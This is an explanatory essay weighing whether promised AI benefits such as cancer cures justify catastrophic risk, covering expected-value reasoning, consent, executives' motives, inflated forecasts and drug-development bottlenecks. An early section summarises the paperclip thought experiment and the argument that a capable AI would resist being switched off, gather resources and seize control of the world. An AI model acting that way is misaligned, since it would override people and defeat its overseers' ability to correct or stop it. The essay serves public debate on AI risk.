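# Do promises of AI abundance and cured disease excuse reckless risk? The charge, the evidence and the replies

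## The argument from benefits and the charge against it

The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence say that it will cure diseases, lengthen lives and make most goods cheap. Some of their leaders also say that it could kill everyone. According to the argument from benefits, the expected good justifies building the technology soon despite the danger. Critics charge that the companies exaggerate the benefits, gain from doing so, and use the exaggerated benefits to excuse a risk to billions of people who never agreed to it.

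Cancer is the standard example. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), with the physician Emilia Javorsky, presents the dispute as turning on whether AI far smarter than people can cure the disease. If it can, anyone who slows it is in effect letting patients die, and the biggest risk is going too slowly. If it cannot, the promise is cover for a dangerous race.

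There are more than two possibilities, though. AI could deliver the promised cure and the race to build it could still be reckless, because the chance of disaster is too high or because a safer kind of AI would have found the same cure. It's also possible that the cure will never come and that the race doesn't threaten human survival, because nobody can build the kind of AI that people fear.

### Superintelligence, alignment and catastrophic risk

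Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is the stage beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2006 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgment and dealing with other people. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a philosophical essay that quotes this definition, notes that people now tend to assume superintelligence will come from large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or something like them. Bostrom left that open, and his definition would fit a network of computers or a mass of cultured brain tissue, conscious or not.

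Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else and can do harm without malice. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine whose makers tell it to produce as many paperclips as possible. It turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips because nobody also gave it the goal of leaving people unharmed.

The mathematician Olle Häggström sets out the reasoning behind such stories in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). On this reasoning, people can fairly soon build a machine vastly better than themselves at whatever it takes to seize control of the world. Unless they take care to align its goals with human values, it may develop very different goals and put those first. Häggström adds that nearly any goal gives a capable system reason to keep itself running and to gather resources. A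 machine built to make paperclips, for example, can't make them if someone switches it off. Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently removes its control over its own future. Many authors call roughly the same thing "existential risk."

### Four premises

Defenders often give the benefit argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four premises:

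1. The benefits of advanced AI are vast.
2. People can get those benefits only with advanced AI, and they need it soon.
3. The expected value of the benefits exceeds the expected loss from catastrophe.
4. The builders may take the risk on everyone's behalf.

An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Call the probability of catastrophe p, the loss it would bring L, and the benefit if all goes well B. The third premise is then that (1 − p) × B is larger than p × L. The second premise limits B to the benefits people would miss if developers didn't pursue superintelligence quickly. If a slower or more specialized system would cure a given cancer just as early, that cure drops out of B, and the remaining benefits have to justify the same risk.

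Critics of the first premise doubt that a shortage of intelligence is holding the benefits back. Javorsky argues this about cancer. In *F cancer*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, takes up her example of new antibiotics, which earn little because doctors must use them sparingly to avoid breeding resistance, and which a cleverer machine would not make profitable. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues more generally that intelligence has many dimensions, so anyone who promises a superior kind should say in which respects it will be superior and how that would end poverty or stop the climate from warming. The essay finds very little such explanation. This is an objection to the case for the first premise, and the premise could still be true.

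A critic can accept one half of the second premise and reject the other. According to *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, in Transformer, the leading developers are racing to build self-improving models on the assumption that problems as hard as cancer require superintelligence. A critic could reject that assumption and still expect AI to transform medicine. The other half of the premise is "soon". Emma Pierson, a professor of AI at Berkeley, carries a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as willing to wait somewhat longer for a cure, even if it means losing her fertility, if waiting lets society "approach this new world more carefully". Her view carries some weight because the argument appeals to the interests of people in her position, but she cannot speak for all of them, and a patient with months to live might well disagree.

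Häggström (2025) argues against the third premise in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* by imagining a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström concedes that AI might do far more good than saving five minutes, but points out that the possible loss is also far greater than four lives. Bostrom instead compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in a recent paper that mostly favours an early launch and that Häggström discusses in *Full speed ahead!* Much of the disagreement is about what happens if nobody takes the risk, since the family would only get home five minutes late but the patient would die.

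People who agree on the stakes must still decide how much risk is too much. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström thinks that number deserves serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers still dispute whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI, and put his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one product at a time. If every new model carried an independent 2 percent chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

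The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (2026) that people's fears about AI concern the loss of human agency and purpose, and that a cure would not address those fears. If she is right, a calculation in years of healthy life leaves out much of what people think they stand to lose.

The fourth premise concerns permission and can fail even when the other three hold. A surgeon who is right about an operation still needs the patient's agreement. The taxi driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked very few people or none, as Häggström remarks. However, the medical rule does not transfer easily. Giving every person a veto would block any project that affects many people, but without a veto some people bear the risk without having consented. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent through elections in which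 AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he names a solid majority of the world's population as a reasonable minimum. A defender can reply that delay is also a choice some people make for others, and that a patient who dies waiting for a drug did not vote to wait. This reply has force, but it supports asking the public at least as much as it supports leaving the decision to companies.

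### Lying, error, motivated reasoning and rationalization

The charge against the builders concerns both the premises and the people who assert them. When critics accuse the people, they often conflate several accusations that require different proof. Suppose an executive announces that AI will cure most cancers within ten years, and ten years later it has not. She may have lied, meaning she did not believe the claim when she made it. She may have made an honest error, weighing the evidence fairly but making a forecast that turned out wrong. Or she may have fallen into motivated reasoning, where she wanted the claim to be true, judged the evidence for it more leniently than the evidence against it, and came to believe it sincerely.

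Rationalization is different because it concerns the link between a reason and a choice. An executive rationalizes if she decided to build AI for money, fame, or fear of a rival, and then offered a cure for disease as her reason. The cure may still come, and she may even believe in it. But she would have gone ahead without the promise of a cure, so refuting that promise would not stop her.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, touched on these distinctions in August 2026. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that the claim that AI will cure cancer is now "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people think it deceptive. Calling it deceptive is the first accusation, lying. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called a milder criticism the most accurate: AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises.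 That could also be true of an honest forecaster whose predicted date has not arrived.

Häggström rules out ignorance as an explanation of the AI builders' conduct, since Altman and Amodei have both spoken publicly about the possibility of disaster. He suggests that they may instead think someone else will build the technology if they do not, or that humanity is safer if their own company gets there first. They may also be overconfident about solving alignment in time, or be following the market. Häggström admits that speculating about other people's minds is fraught, and he adds that explaining a behaviour does not excuse it. None of these explanations involves curing disease. If they are complete, talk of cures is rationalization even when the speaker is sincere. In *Full speed ahead!* he also worries that Amodei is prone to motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by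 money.

### Why a bad motive does not refute a claim

Even if a critic could prove all of this about motives, the promise might still be true. Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to accept or reject a claim solely because of its origin. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who said he discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring structure, so chemists had to test the idea.

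The origin of a claim sometimes matters. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, says that a claim's history may be informative even though it need not determine whether the claim is true. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a textbook entry, describes the mistake as discrediting a claim by its origin when that origin is irrelevant to the claim. A speaker's stake in a claim is relevant when the listener has only the speaker's word to go on.

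Suppose a listener gives the ten-year cancer claim a 30 percent chance of being true. An independent oncologist then endorses it, and the listener knows that she had an 80 percent chance of doing so if it were true and a 20 percent chance if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the listener should now give the claim about a 63 percent chance. If the endorsement came instead from an executive who is raising money, and who had a 95 percent chance of endorsing the claim if it were true and a 90 percent chance if it were false, the listener should move only from 30 percent to about 31 percent. The executive's endorsement is very weak evidence for the claim, but it is not evidence against it, so the listener would be wrong to conclude from it that the cure will not come.

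Real executives are harder to judge than this. They have an interest in the claim, but they also see unreleased systems that outsiders do not. A statement deserves more trust when it goes against the speaker's interests, which is why warnings from AI companies about their own products can sound so convincing. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had all endorsed the idea within nine hours.

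Not everyone accepted that the warning went against the companies' interests. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the regulated companies. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, set aside whether the executives were sincere and argued that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid the harms AI already does. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accepted that the motives may be self-serving but thought that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Their logic is right, since it is a mistake to reject a claim about a danger, or about a cure, just because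 a rich man made it.

### Two camps of critics

The people who reject the benefit argument fall roughly into two camps that agree on little else. One camp thinks that companies oversell AI. Its best-known members include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the philosopher Émile Torres, the linguist Emily Bender, the science writer Adam Becker and Marcus. They mainly dispute the first premise, and most of them are concerned with existing harms such as discrimination, surveillance and pollution. The AI Now Institute, a research group close to this camp, complains in *The AGI Mythology* that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who set aside the climate costs of data centers, arguing that people will not coordinate to solve climate change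 and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. His reasoning has the same form as the argument about cancer. AI Now also holds that people who warn of extinction add to the hype, because they too describe AI as all-powerful.

A critic in this camp can call the builders reckless without believing in superintelligence. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race tend to care less about the damage they do on the way.

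The other camp thinks that AI is, or soon will be, dangerously powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, they write that the situation is not hopeless, because nobody has built superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it. This camp also includes Häggström and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published a widely signed open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. These critics dispute the third and fourth premises, and some of them accept much of the first. Häggström writes that the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent" if somebody builds a superintelligence and aligns it successfully, a claim that few people in the first camp would accept.

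AI ethicists and AI safety researchers compete for attention, and the competition has turned bitter. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström counts among the ethicists, has dismissed extinction risk as a "ghost story". Häggström finds that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethicists, though he says he sympathizes more with the safety researchers. He would like both groups to unite against accelerationists, whose main fear is that caution and regulation will hold AI back. But in a public debate in 2023, the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell and the accelerationist Yann LeCun argued together against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark that AI poses no existential risk. Torres groups safety researchers with accelerationists because the two communities share intellectual roots.

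The two camps' arguments overlap on cancer. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, yet she argues against the first premise, and Marcus borrows from her argument. On most other questions, a defender of the benefit argument has to answer the camps separately, and an answer to one can strengthen the other's objection. Proof that AI is far more capable than Bender believes would damage the first camp's case but give Yudkowsky more reason for alarm. A defender who reassures Yudkowsky that superintelligence is still a long way off gives up the "soon" in the second premise.

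## What AI leaders promise, and how the claims grow

A defender of the benefit argument has to say how much good advanced AI would do, by when, and on what conditions. AI leaders have offered answers to all three. Other people tend to leave out the conditions when they repeat the promise, and sometimes the leaders do too.

### Amodei's compressed century

The most detailed promises are in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He predicts that in the five to ten years after it arrives, biology and medicine will advance as far as human researchers would have taken them in 50 to 100 years. He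 describes the essay as a sketch of what might happen if everything goes right.

| Area | Amodei's forecast in 2024 | His qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Worldwide eradication depends on poverty and access |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95 percent or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
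| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes and others | Improved treatment | He does not specify a cure |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it, probably | Conditions rooted in brain structure may be harder |
| Lifespan | Doubled, to about 150 years | Trials would need reliable measures of ageing |
| Poor countries | Economic growth of 20 percent a year | A "dream scenario", not what happens by default |

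Amodei admits that he has no rigorous method for his medical forecasts and that their details will almost certainly be wrong. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace they would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, and a 95 percent cut would take almost 150 years. To achieve that cut in a decade, AI would have to do more than fit a century of progress at the current rate into ten years. He also calls a doubled lifespan "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But he acknowledges that medicine achieved this mostly by preventing early deaths, especially of children, and slowing ageing in adults is a different task.

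The growth figure roughly fits his timeline. He says that 20 percent annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's level of output per person in five to ten years. The region's output was about $2,000 a person when he wrote. At that rate it would reach about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, which is near China's level at the time. The region would need the whole decade, and longer if its population kept growing.

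In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay mostly about danger, Amodei recalls suggesting that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year might be possible, but he doesn't mention that the 20 percent was a dream scenario for the developing world. He also expects a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade", but in 2024 he had applied the compression to biology, medicine and neuroscience and said he was less confident about the economy.

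In August 2026 he posted that "it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years". *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026) quotes the post and an objection from the cardiologist Eric Topol that there is no precedent for new drugs changing everything so fast. Topol nonetheless considers himself a Hassabis superfan, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*.

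Amodei's 2024 and 2026 forecasts give the same dates, although the ten years used to start only when powerful AI arrived. In 2024 he wrote that, on an aggressive timeline, everything on his medical list might come true in 7 to 12 years, which means 2031 to 2036. Five to ten years from August 2026 is also 2031 to 2036. But his goal has grown from preventing Alzheimer's and treating heart disease better to curing most disease. He also attaches a condition to the forecast only some of the time. He repeated it in September 2026 after Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found a possible new gene-editing mechanism, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026). Jiemian News (2026), a Chinese outlet, reported that he made the September forecast depend on using AI at every stage of biomedical research.

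### Hassabis, Altman, Andreessen and Kurzweil

Hassabis has promised at least as much in far less detail. In a 2025 interview with the American television programme 60 Minutes, he predicted AGI within five to ten years and "radical abundance", which CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* explains as the elimination of scarcity. He said that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI could maybe cut the time to months or even weeks. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that a few weeks later he was talking about colonizing the galaxy "beginning in 2030". He told Fortune (2026) that his company's mission is solving intelligence "and then using it to solve everything else".

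Altman's promises are more about abundance than medicine. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which would be early 2030 if he meant two thousand days and 2049 if he meant nine thousand. He also wrote that fixing the climate and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s. A few months later, while arguing for much larger data centers, he suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to work out how to cure cancer.

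The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes furthest, turning the promise of AI into an accusation against those who would slow it. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". He doesn't estimate how many lives AI would save, or when. He also claims more than the argument from AI's benefits needs, because by saying "any" he rules out the possibility that a delay could save lives on balance by preventing a fatal accident.

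The promise of a much longer life is older than today's chatbots. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. In 2016 he expected it around 2029, and by 2024 he expected it in the early 2030s. Amodei borrows the idea but cautions that it may not be biologically possible. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey suggested in 2004 that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60, a claim that can't be confirmed before 2944.

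### "Could" becomes "will"

Hassabis hedged repeatedly when he talked about disease on 60 Minutes. VentureBeat quotes him: "I think one day maybe we can cure all disease". When asked whether AI could end disease, he said it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so", and that he didn't see why not.

Fanatical Futurist's *Biotech and enhanced humans* (2025) introduces these remarks by saying Hassabis had indicated that AI "will be the end of all diseases", although the quotation directly below includes the "maybe". By June 2026, the blurb for a video interview, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026), described him as believing that AI "will help cure every disease on Earth within a decade". Critics also make Hassabis sound surer than he was. Huffington wants to deflate the claim, but she joins the end of one answer to the next and leaves out "one day maybe".

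Journalists sometimes tone claims down instead. When Amodei posted that it would be possible to cure most disease, Fox Business and The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) both summarized this as saying that AI "could help cure" most diseases. Sometimes the speaker removes the hedge himself. Anthropic's founders wrote to investors of "potentially curing" major diseases, while in the company's investor video of November 2026 Amodei said that four of them "will be relics of the past", as The Next Web's *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer* (2026) reported.

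Dropping a "maybe" can greatly distort an expected-value argument. Suppose a forecaster gives a cure a 30 percent chance even if AI development goes well. The cure should then count for 30 percent of its full value. Readers who hear "will" count all of it, which more than triples the benefit they count from the cure, while the probability of catastrophe stays the same. Dropping the "could" from a warning about extinction overstates the risk in the same way.

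### Credit for the wrong kind of AI

Claims also grow when people treat the success of narrow AI, meaning a system built for one kind of task, as evidence of what chatbots or a future superintelligence will do. Hassabis and Amodei both cite AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicted the structures of 200 million proteins and earned Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. Hassabis argues that designing drugs in weeks sounds incredible today, but so did predicting protein structures. Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain". AlphaFold is good evidence that AI can solve a hard scientific problem, but much weaker evidence that a general-purpose model will cure schizophrenia.

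Climate change is the best-documented case. In *The AI climate hoax* (February 2026), the energy analyst Ketan Joshi tested the common defence that data centers are worth their pollution because AI will help solve climate change. He and his partners collected 154 prominent claims from companies such as Google and Microsoft and institutions such as the International Energy Agency, and recorded which kind of AI each claim concerned and what evidence came with it.

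Most of the claimed benefits came from what Joshi calls traditional AI, meaning older, smaller forms of machine learning that use less energy, such as a program that forecasts a wind farm's output. He argues that most of the new harm probably comes from generative AI, the energy-intensive systems that produce text and images for consumers. Because both are called "AI", a company can claim that the savings from wind forecasting offset the electricity that chatbots use, even though it could have had the forecasting without the chatbots. The study found no case in which ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

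The evidence behind the claims was thin for both kinds of AI. Of the 154 claims, 26 percent cited published academic papers, 36 percent cited nothing, and the remaining 38 percent relied on other material, such as corporate websites.

Six environmental groups and coalitions commissioned and published the study, among them Friends of the Earth U.S., Beyond Fossil Fuels and Stand.earth, all of which campaign against fossil fuels. As with the executives, their interest is a reason to check the work but not to reject it. The problems are mostly in the publicity. *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax*, a press release from Climate Action Against Disinformation, one of the groups, calls 74 percent of the claims "unproven" in its headline. That figure covers every claim that did not cite an academic paper. A company can measure a real saving without publishing it in a journal, and a claim that does cite a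 paper may still go beyond what the paper found. In the same release, a campaigner says that generative AI's energy use far outweighs any climate benefits. A count of citations can't establish that, because it measures neither the benefits nor the energy use. It also can't show that companies deliberately blur the two kinds of AI, as Joshi and his partners allege.

A company could fairly reply that the study collected prominent claims instead of a random sample, and that it gave a passing remark the same weight as a global forecast. These limits make it hard to say how much AI helps the climate. But the evidence is still missing, and a company that cites climate benefits as a reason to build more data centers should be able to provide it.

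### A number that outlives its source

Google has often cited an estimate that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030. It published the estimate in a 2023 report written with the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The number comes from an article the consultancy published in January 2021. Its consultants reported that, in their experience with clients, AI could cut an organization's emissions by 5 to 10 percent, and they calculated that the same percentage cut worldwide would be 2.6 to 5.3 billion tons a year.

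The multiplication is correct, but the assumption behind it is doubtful. Companies that hire consultants to cut their emissions aren't typical of the world's farms, power stations and homes, and what one firm could save doesn't show what everyone will do. Someone who reads the number in a technology company's report is unlikely to notice this, because a percentage of global emissions looks like the result of a climate model.

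The estimate dates from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out. It describes the kinds of AI that consultants were selling to clients in 2020, so even if it is accurate, it can't justify the electricity that chatbots use now.

Schmidt dismissed the climate harm of data centers without citing a number. In the remark that AI Now objects to, made at a summit on AI and energy in Washington in October 2024, he said that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway" and that he would rather bet on AI than constrain it. The remark is useful because he openly grants the present harm and offers the future benefit as the excuse. But the argument fails even if he is right that the world will miss its goals. Each additional ton of carbon dioxide adds to the warming, so missing a target by a little is better than missing it by a lot. He also gave no date by which AI should have solved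 the problem, so nobody can ever show that he was wrong.

### Promises without a test

People can test a promise only if they know what is supposed to happen and by when. Amodei's cancer forecast is easier to test than most, because cancer registries could show whether deaths and new cases had fallen by 95 percent. But his ten years start when powerful AI arrives, and nobody is responsible for declaring that it has. If cancer is still common in 2036, he can say that powerful AI arrived later than he had hoped, so the deadline might never pass.

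Hassabis made one promise that was easy to test. He said Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he founded as an offshoot of DeepMind, would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025. In July 2025 the company was still preparing for its first human trials, according to *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI* (Nolan, 2025). In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (Reuters, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that he later said he "misspoke" and had meant pre-clinical work, the testing that comes before any trial in people. In the same report, he said the company had shown its approach to be "fundamentally sound" and would continue its "mission to solve all disease". On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised another $5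 billion, which Hassabis said would help to drive the first programs "towards clinical trials".

A year's delay is ordinary in drug development and is little evidence about whether AI can design good drugs. Still, the company has yet to test a medicine in a patient, which is the most important test of its approach. Outsiders caught the delay only because Hassabis had named an event and a year. Vague promises, such as the mission to solve all disease, are safer to make because they include no event or date against which anyone could measure a delay.

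### How earlier forecasts turned out

IBM's Watson computer beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the company soon promised to transform cancer care. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on an advisory system built on Watson, then shelved it without using it to treat patients. A separate product, Watson for Oncology, reached hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations from the system, which developers had trained largely on a small number of invented cases. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022. Winning a quiz was little evidence that Watson could help treat cancer, and the climate claims make a similar mistake.

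In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Nine years later American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology and still couldn't find enough radiologists. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He had meant only the reading of images, and he believed he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That reasonably defends his view of the technology, but a hospital that had taken his advice would still have been short of doctors. He also had no product to sell, so the failed forecast doesn't prove that he had a bad motive.

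These cases are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of optimistic forecasts fail. Sceptics have also made bad predictions about AI.

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released a paper on 1,018 scientists at a large American company. He reported that those who received an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the work, and newspapers covered it as some of the first solid evidence that AI speeds up science. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. AI may well help materials scientists, but the paper is no longer evidence that it does.

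## What stands between more intelligence and the promised results

How much AI can speed up medicine depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for cells, patients and officials. AI leaders' promises rest on the assumption that people lack cures because nobody has been clever enough to find them, which is sometimes true. More intelligence would greatly help researchers who have no idea why a disease starts. It would help much less if they already had a promising drug and were waiting to see whether the patients who took it lived longer.

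### The bottleneck formula

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up a program less than people expect, because some of its steps have to wait for others. The same reasoning applies to any process whose steps follow one another. If a share p of the total time goes to steps that become s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

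As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of an AI that does a fifth of the work 20 times faster. The whole project becomes only 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast AI would raise that to 1.25.

*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) reports that developing a drug takes an average of 4.5 years for discovery, one year for preclinical testing in the laboratory and in animals, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 years for the three phases of human trials, and 1.5 years from the application for approval to the launch, or 13.5 years in total. *Sustainable rare diseases business and drug access* gives an average of 12 to 13 years. Of the 13.5 years, discovery takes a third, so p is 1/3.

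| What AI speeds up | Years per drug | Speed-up of the whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 13.5 | 1 |
| Discovery, tenfold | 9.45 | 1.43 |
| Discovery, to no time at all | 9 | 1.5 |
| Discovery and preclinical testing, to no time at all | 8 | 1.69 |
| Every step, tenfold | 1.35 | 10 |

Even if Hassabis is right that AI will design drugs in weeks, patients would still wait about nine years for each one. Speeding up the whole process tenfold would cut it to 1.35 years, which is less than the final step alone takes now.

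Discovery is an even smaller share of the total time in newer figures. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, successful drugs from 2011 to 2020 took about 10.5 years from the start of phase I to approval. If the earlier steps still take 5.5 years, the total is 16 years, and instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.39 times as fast. Trials aren't getting faster either. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024.

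However, not all of those ten years are spent watching a disease run its course. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, attributes the slowdown to longer trials, with slow enrolment as a major cause, and to longer gaps between trials. Software might well help with both. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could search health records for suitable patients, which staff now do largely by hand. IQVIA, which runs clinical trials and sells data about them, found that some of the drugs approved between 2020 and 2024 got there years faster than their peers, so treating the whole trial period as fixed is too pessimistic.

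### Javorsky's case

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) doubts that more intelligence would cure cancer. She writes that AI does best where the rules are complete, the goal is clear, feedback is instant and nothing physical gets in the way, as in chess. In medicine, however, doctors see only part of what is happening in a body, the same treatment can help one patient and fail another, and the result may not be known for years.

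One might object that bodies obey the laws of physics, so a powerful enough computer could work out what a drug will do. Javorsky answers on the Center for Humane Technology podcast that a planet covered in processors could not simulate one minute of a human body. That may be true of a simulation that tracks every molecule, but a useful prediction doesn't always need one. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds.

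Javorsky makes a better point when she says AlphaFold had unusually good data. Scientists around the world had spent decades filling a public database with the sequences and structures of proteins, so DeepMind could train a system to predict structure from sequence. Nobody has built anything comparable for cancer. Javorsky says the United States lacks even a national pool of the tumour genetics and scans that hospitals already collect. Mice are a poor substitute for human data, since by her account more than 90 percent of the treatments that look good in mice don't work in people.

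Clinical trials also take time. Covid vaccines, which optimists often cite as a model, reached the public in under a year partly because people who catch Covid show symptoms within 7 to 10 days, volunteers were easy to find, and scientists had already worked on mRNA technology for more than a decade. One estimate is that most trials for cancer or Alzheimer's disease have to follow patients for five or six years, though that is too high as a general rule because many cancer trials measure whether tumours shrink or stop growing and don't wait for deaths. Still, more computing won't make a slow tumour return sooner, and companies can't increase the number of patients available to test the many new molecules that AI may design.

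She also criticizes Amodei's best-known description of powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". She argues that biology already has more brilliant scientists than it has laboratory benches and money for, so the AI geniuses would have to wait for the same resources.

Marcus agrees with most of this but thinks she underrates the need for better algorithms. He quotes David Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, as saying that chatbots do badly at biology and chemistry because they learned from human language and not from molecules. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reported Ricks's view that they were "not particularly good" at such problems. Ricks was judging the models of early 2026. If Marcus is right, cancer research lacks a kind of intelligence, among other things, and the first premise of the benefit argument is partly true.

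### Checking her figures

Javorsky says that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, "by some estimates", only 73 days by 2020, yet cancer mortality has barely moved and the number of new drugs has stayed flat for decades. If she is right, an explosion of intelligence has already happened and patients have gained little from it.

Almost no evidence supports the claim that medical knowledge doubles every 73 days. In *Medical misinformation and “The Bellman’s Fallacy” in the Internet Era*, Tabor (2023) traced the number to a 2011 article on medical education by Peter Densen, which gave no evidence for it. Nineteen of the twenty relevant results in Tabor's web search repeated Densen's figure. The figure is also hard to believe, because anything that doubles every 73 days grows 32-fold in a year and about a quadrillion-fold in ten. According to SciTechDaily, the historian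 Derek de Solla Price estimated in 1960 that science had been growing by 4.7 percent a year since the seventeenth century, which means doubling about every 15 years.

Even a good count of publications would measure neither medical progress nor intelligence. *The augmented physician* points out that much of the growth in publications consists of small refinements, exploratory findings and studies of uneven quality, while the treatment of common conditions changes slowly. If researchers publish far more than any person can read, a machine that could read all of it and connect the results might be what is missing, and Javorsky's figure would then support Amodei's case.

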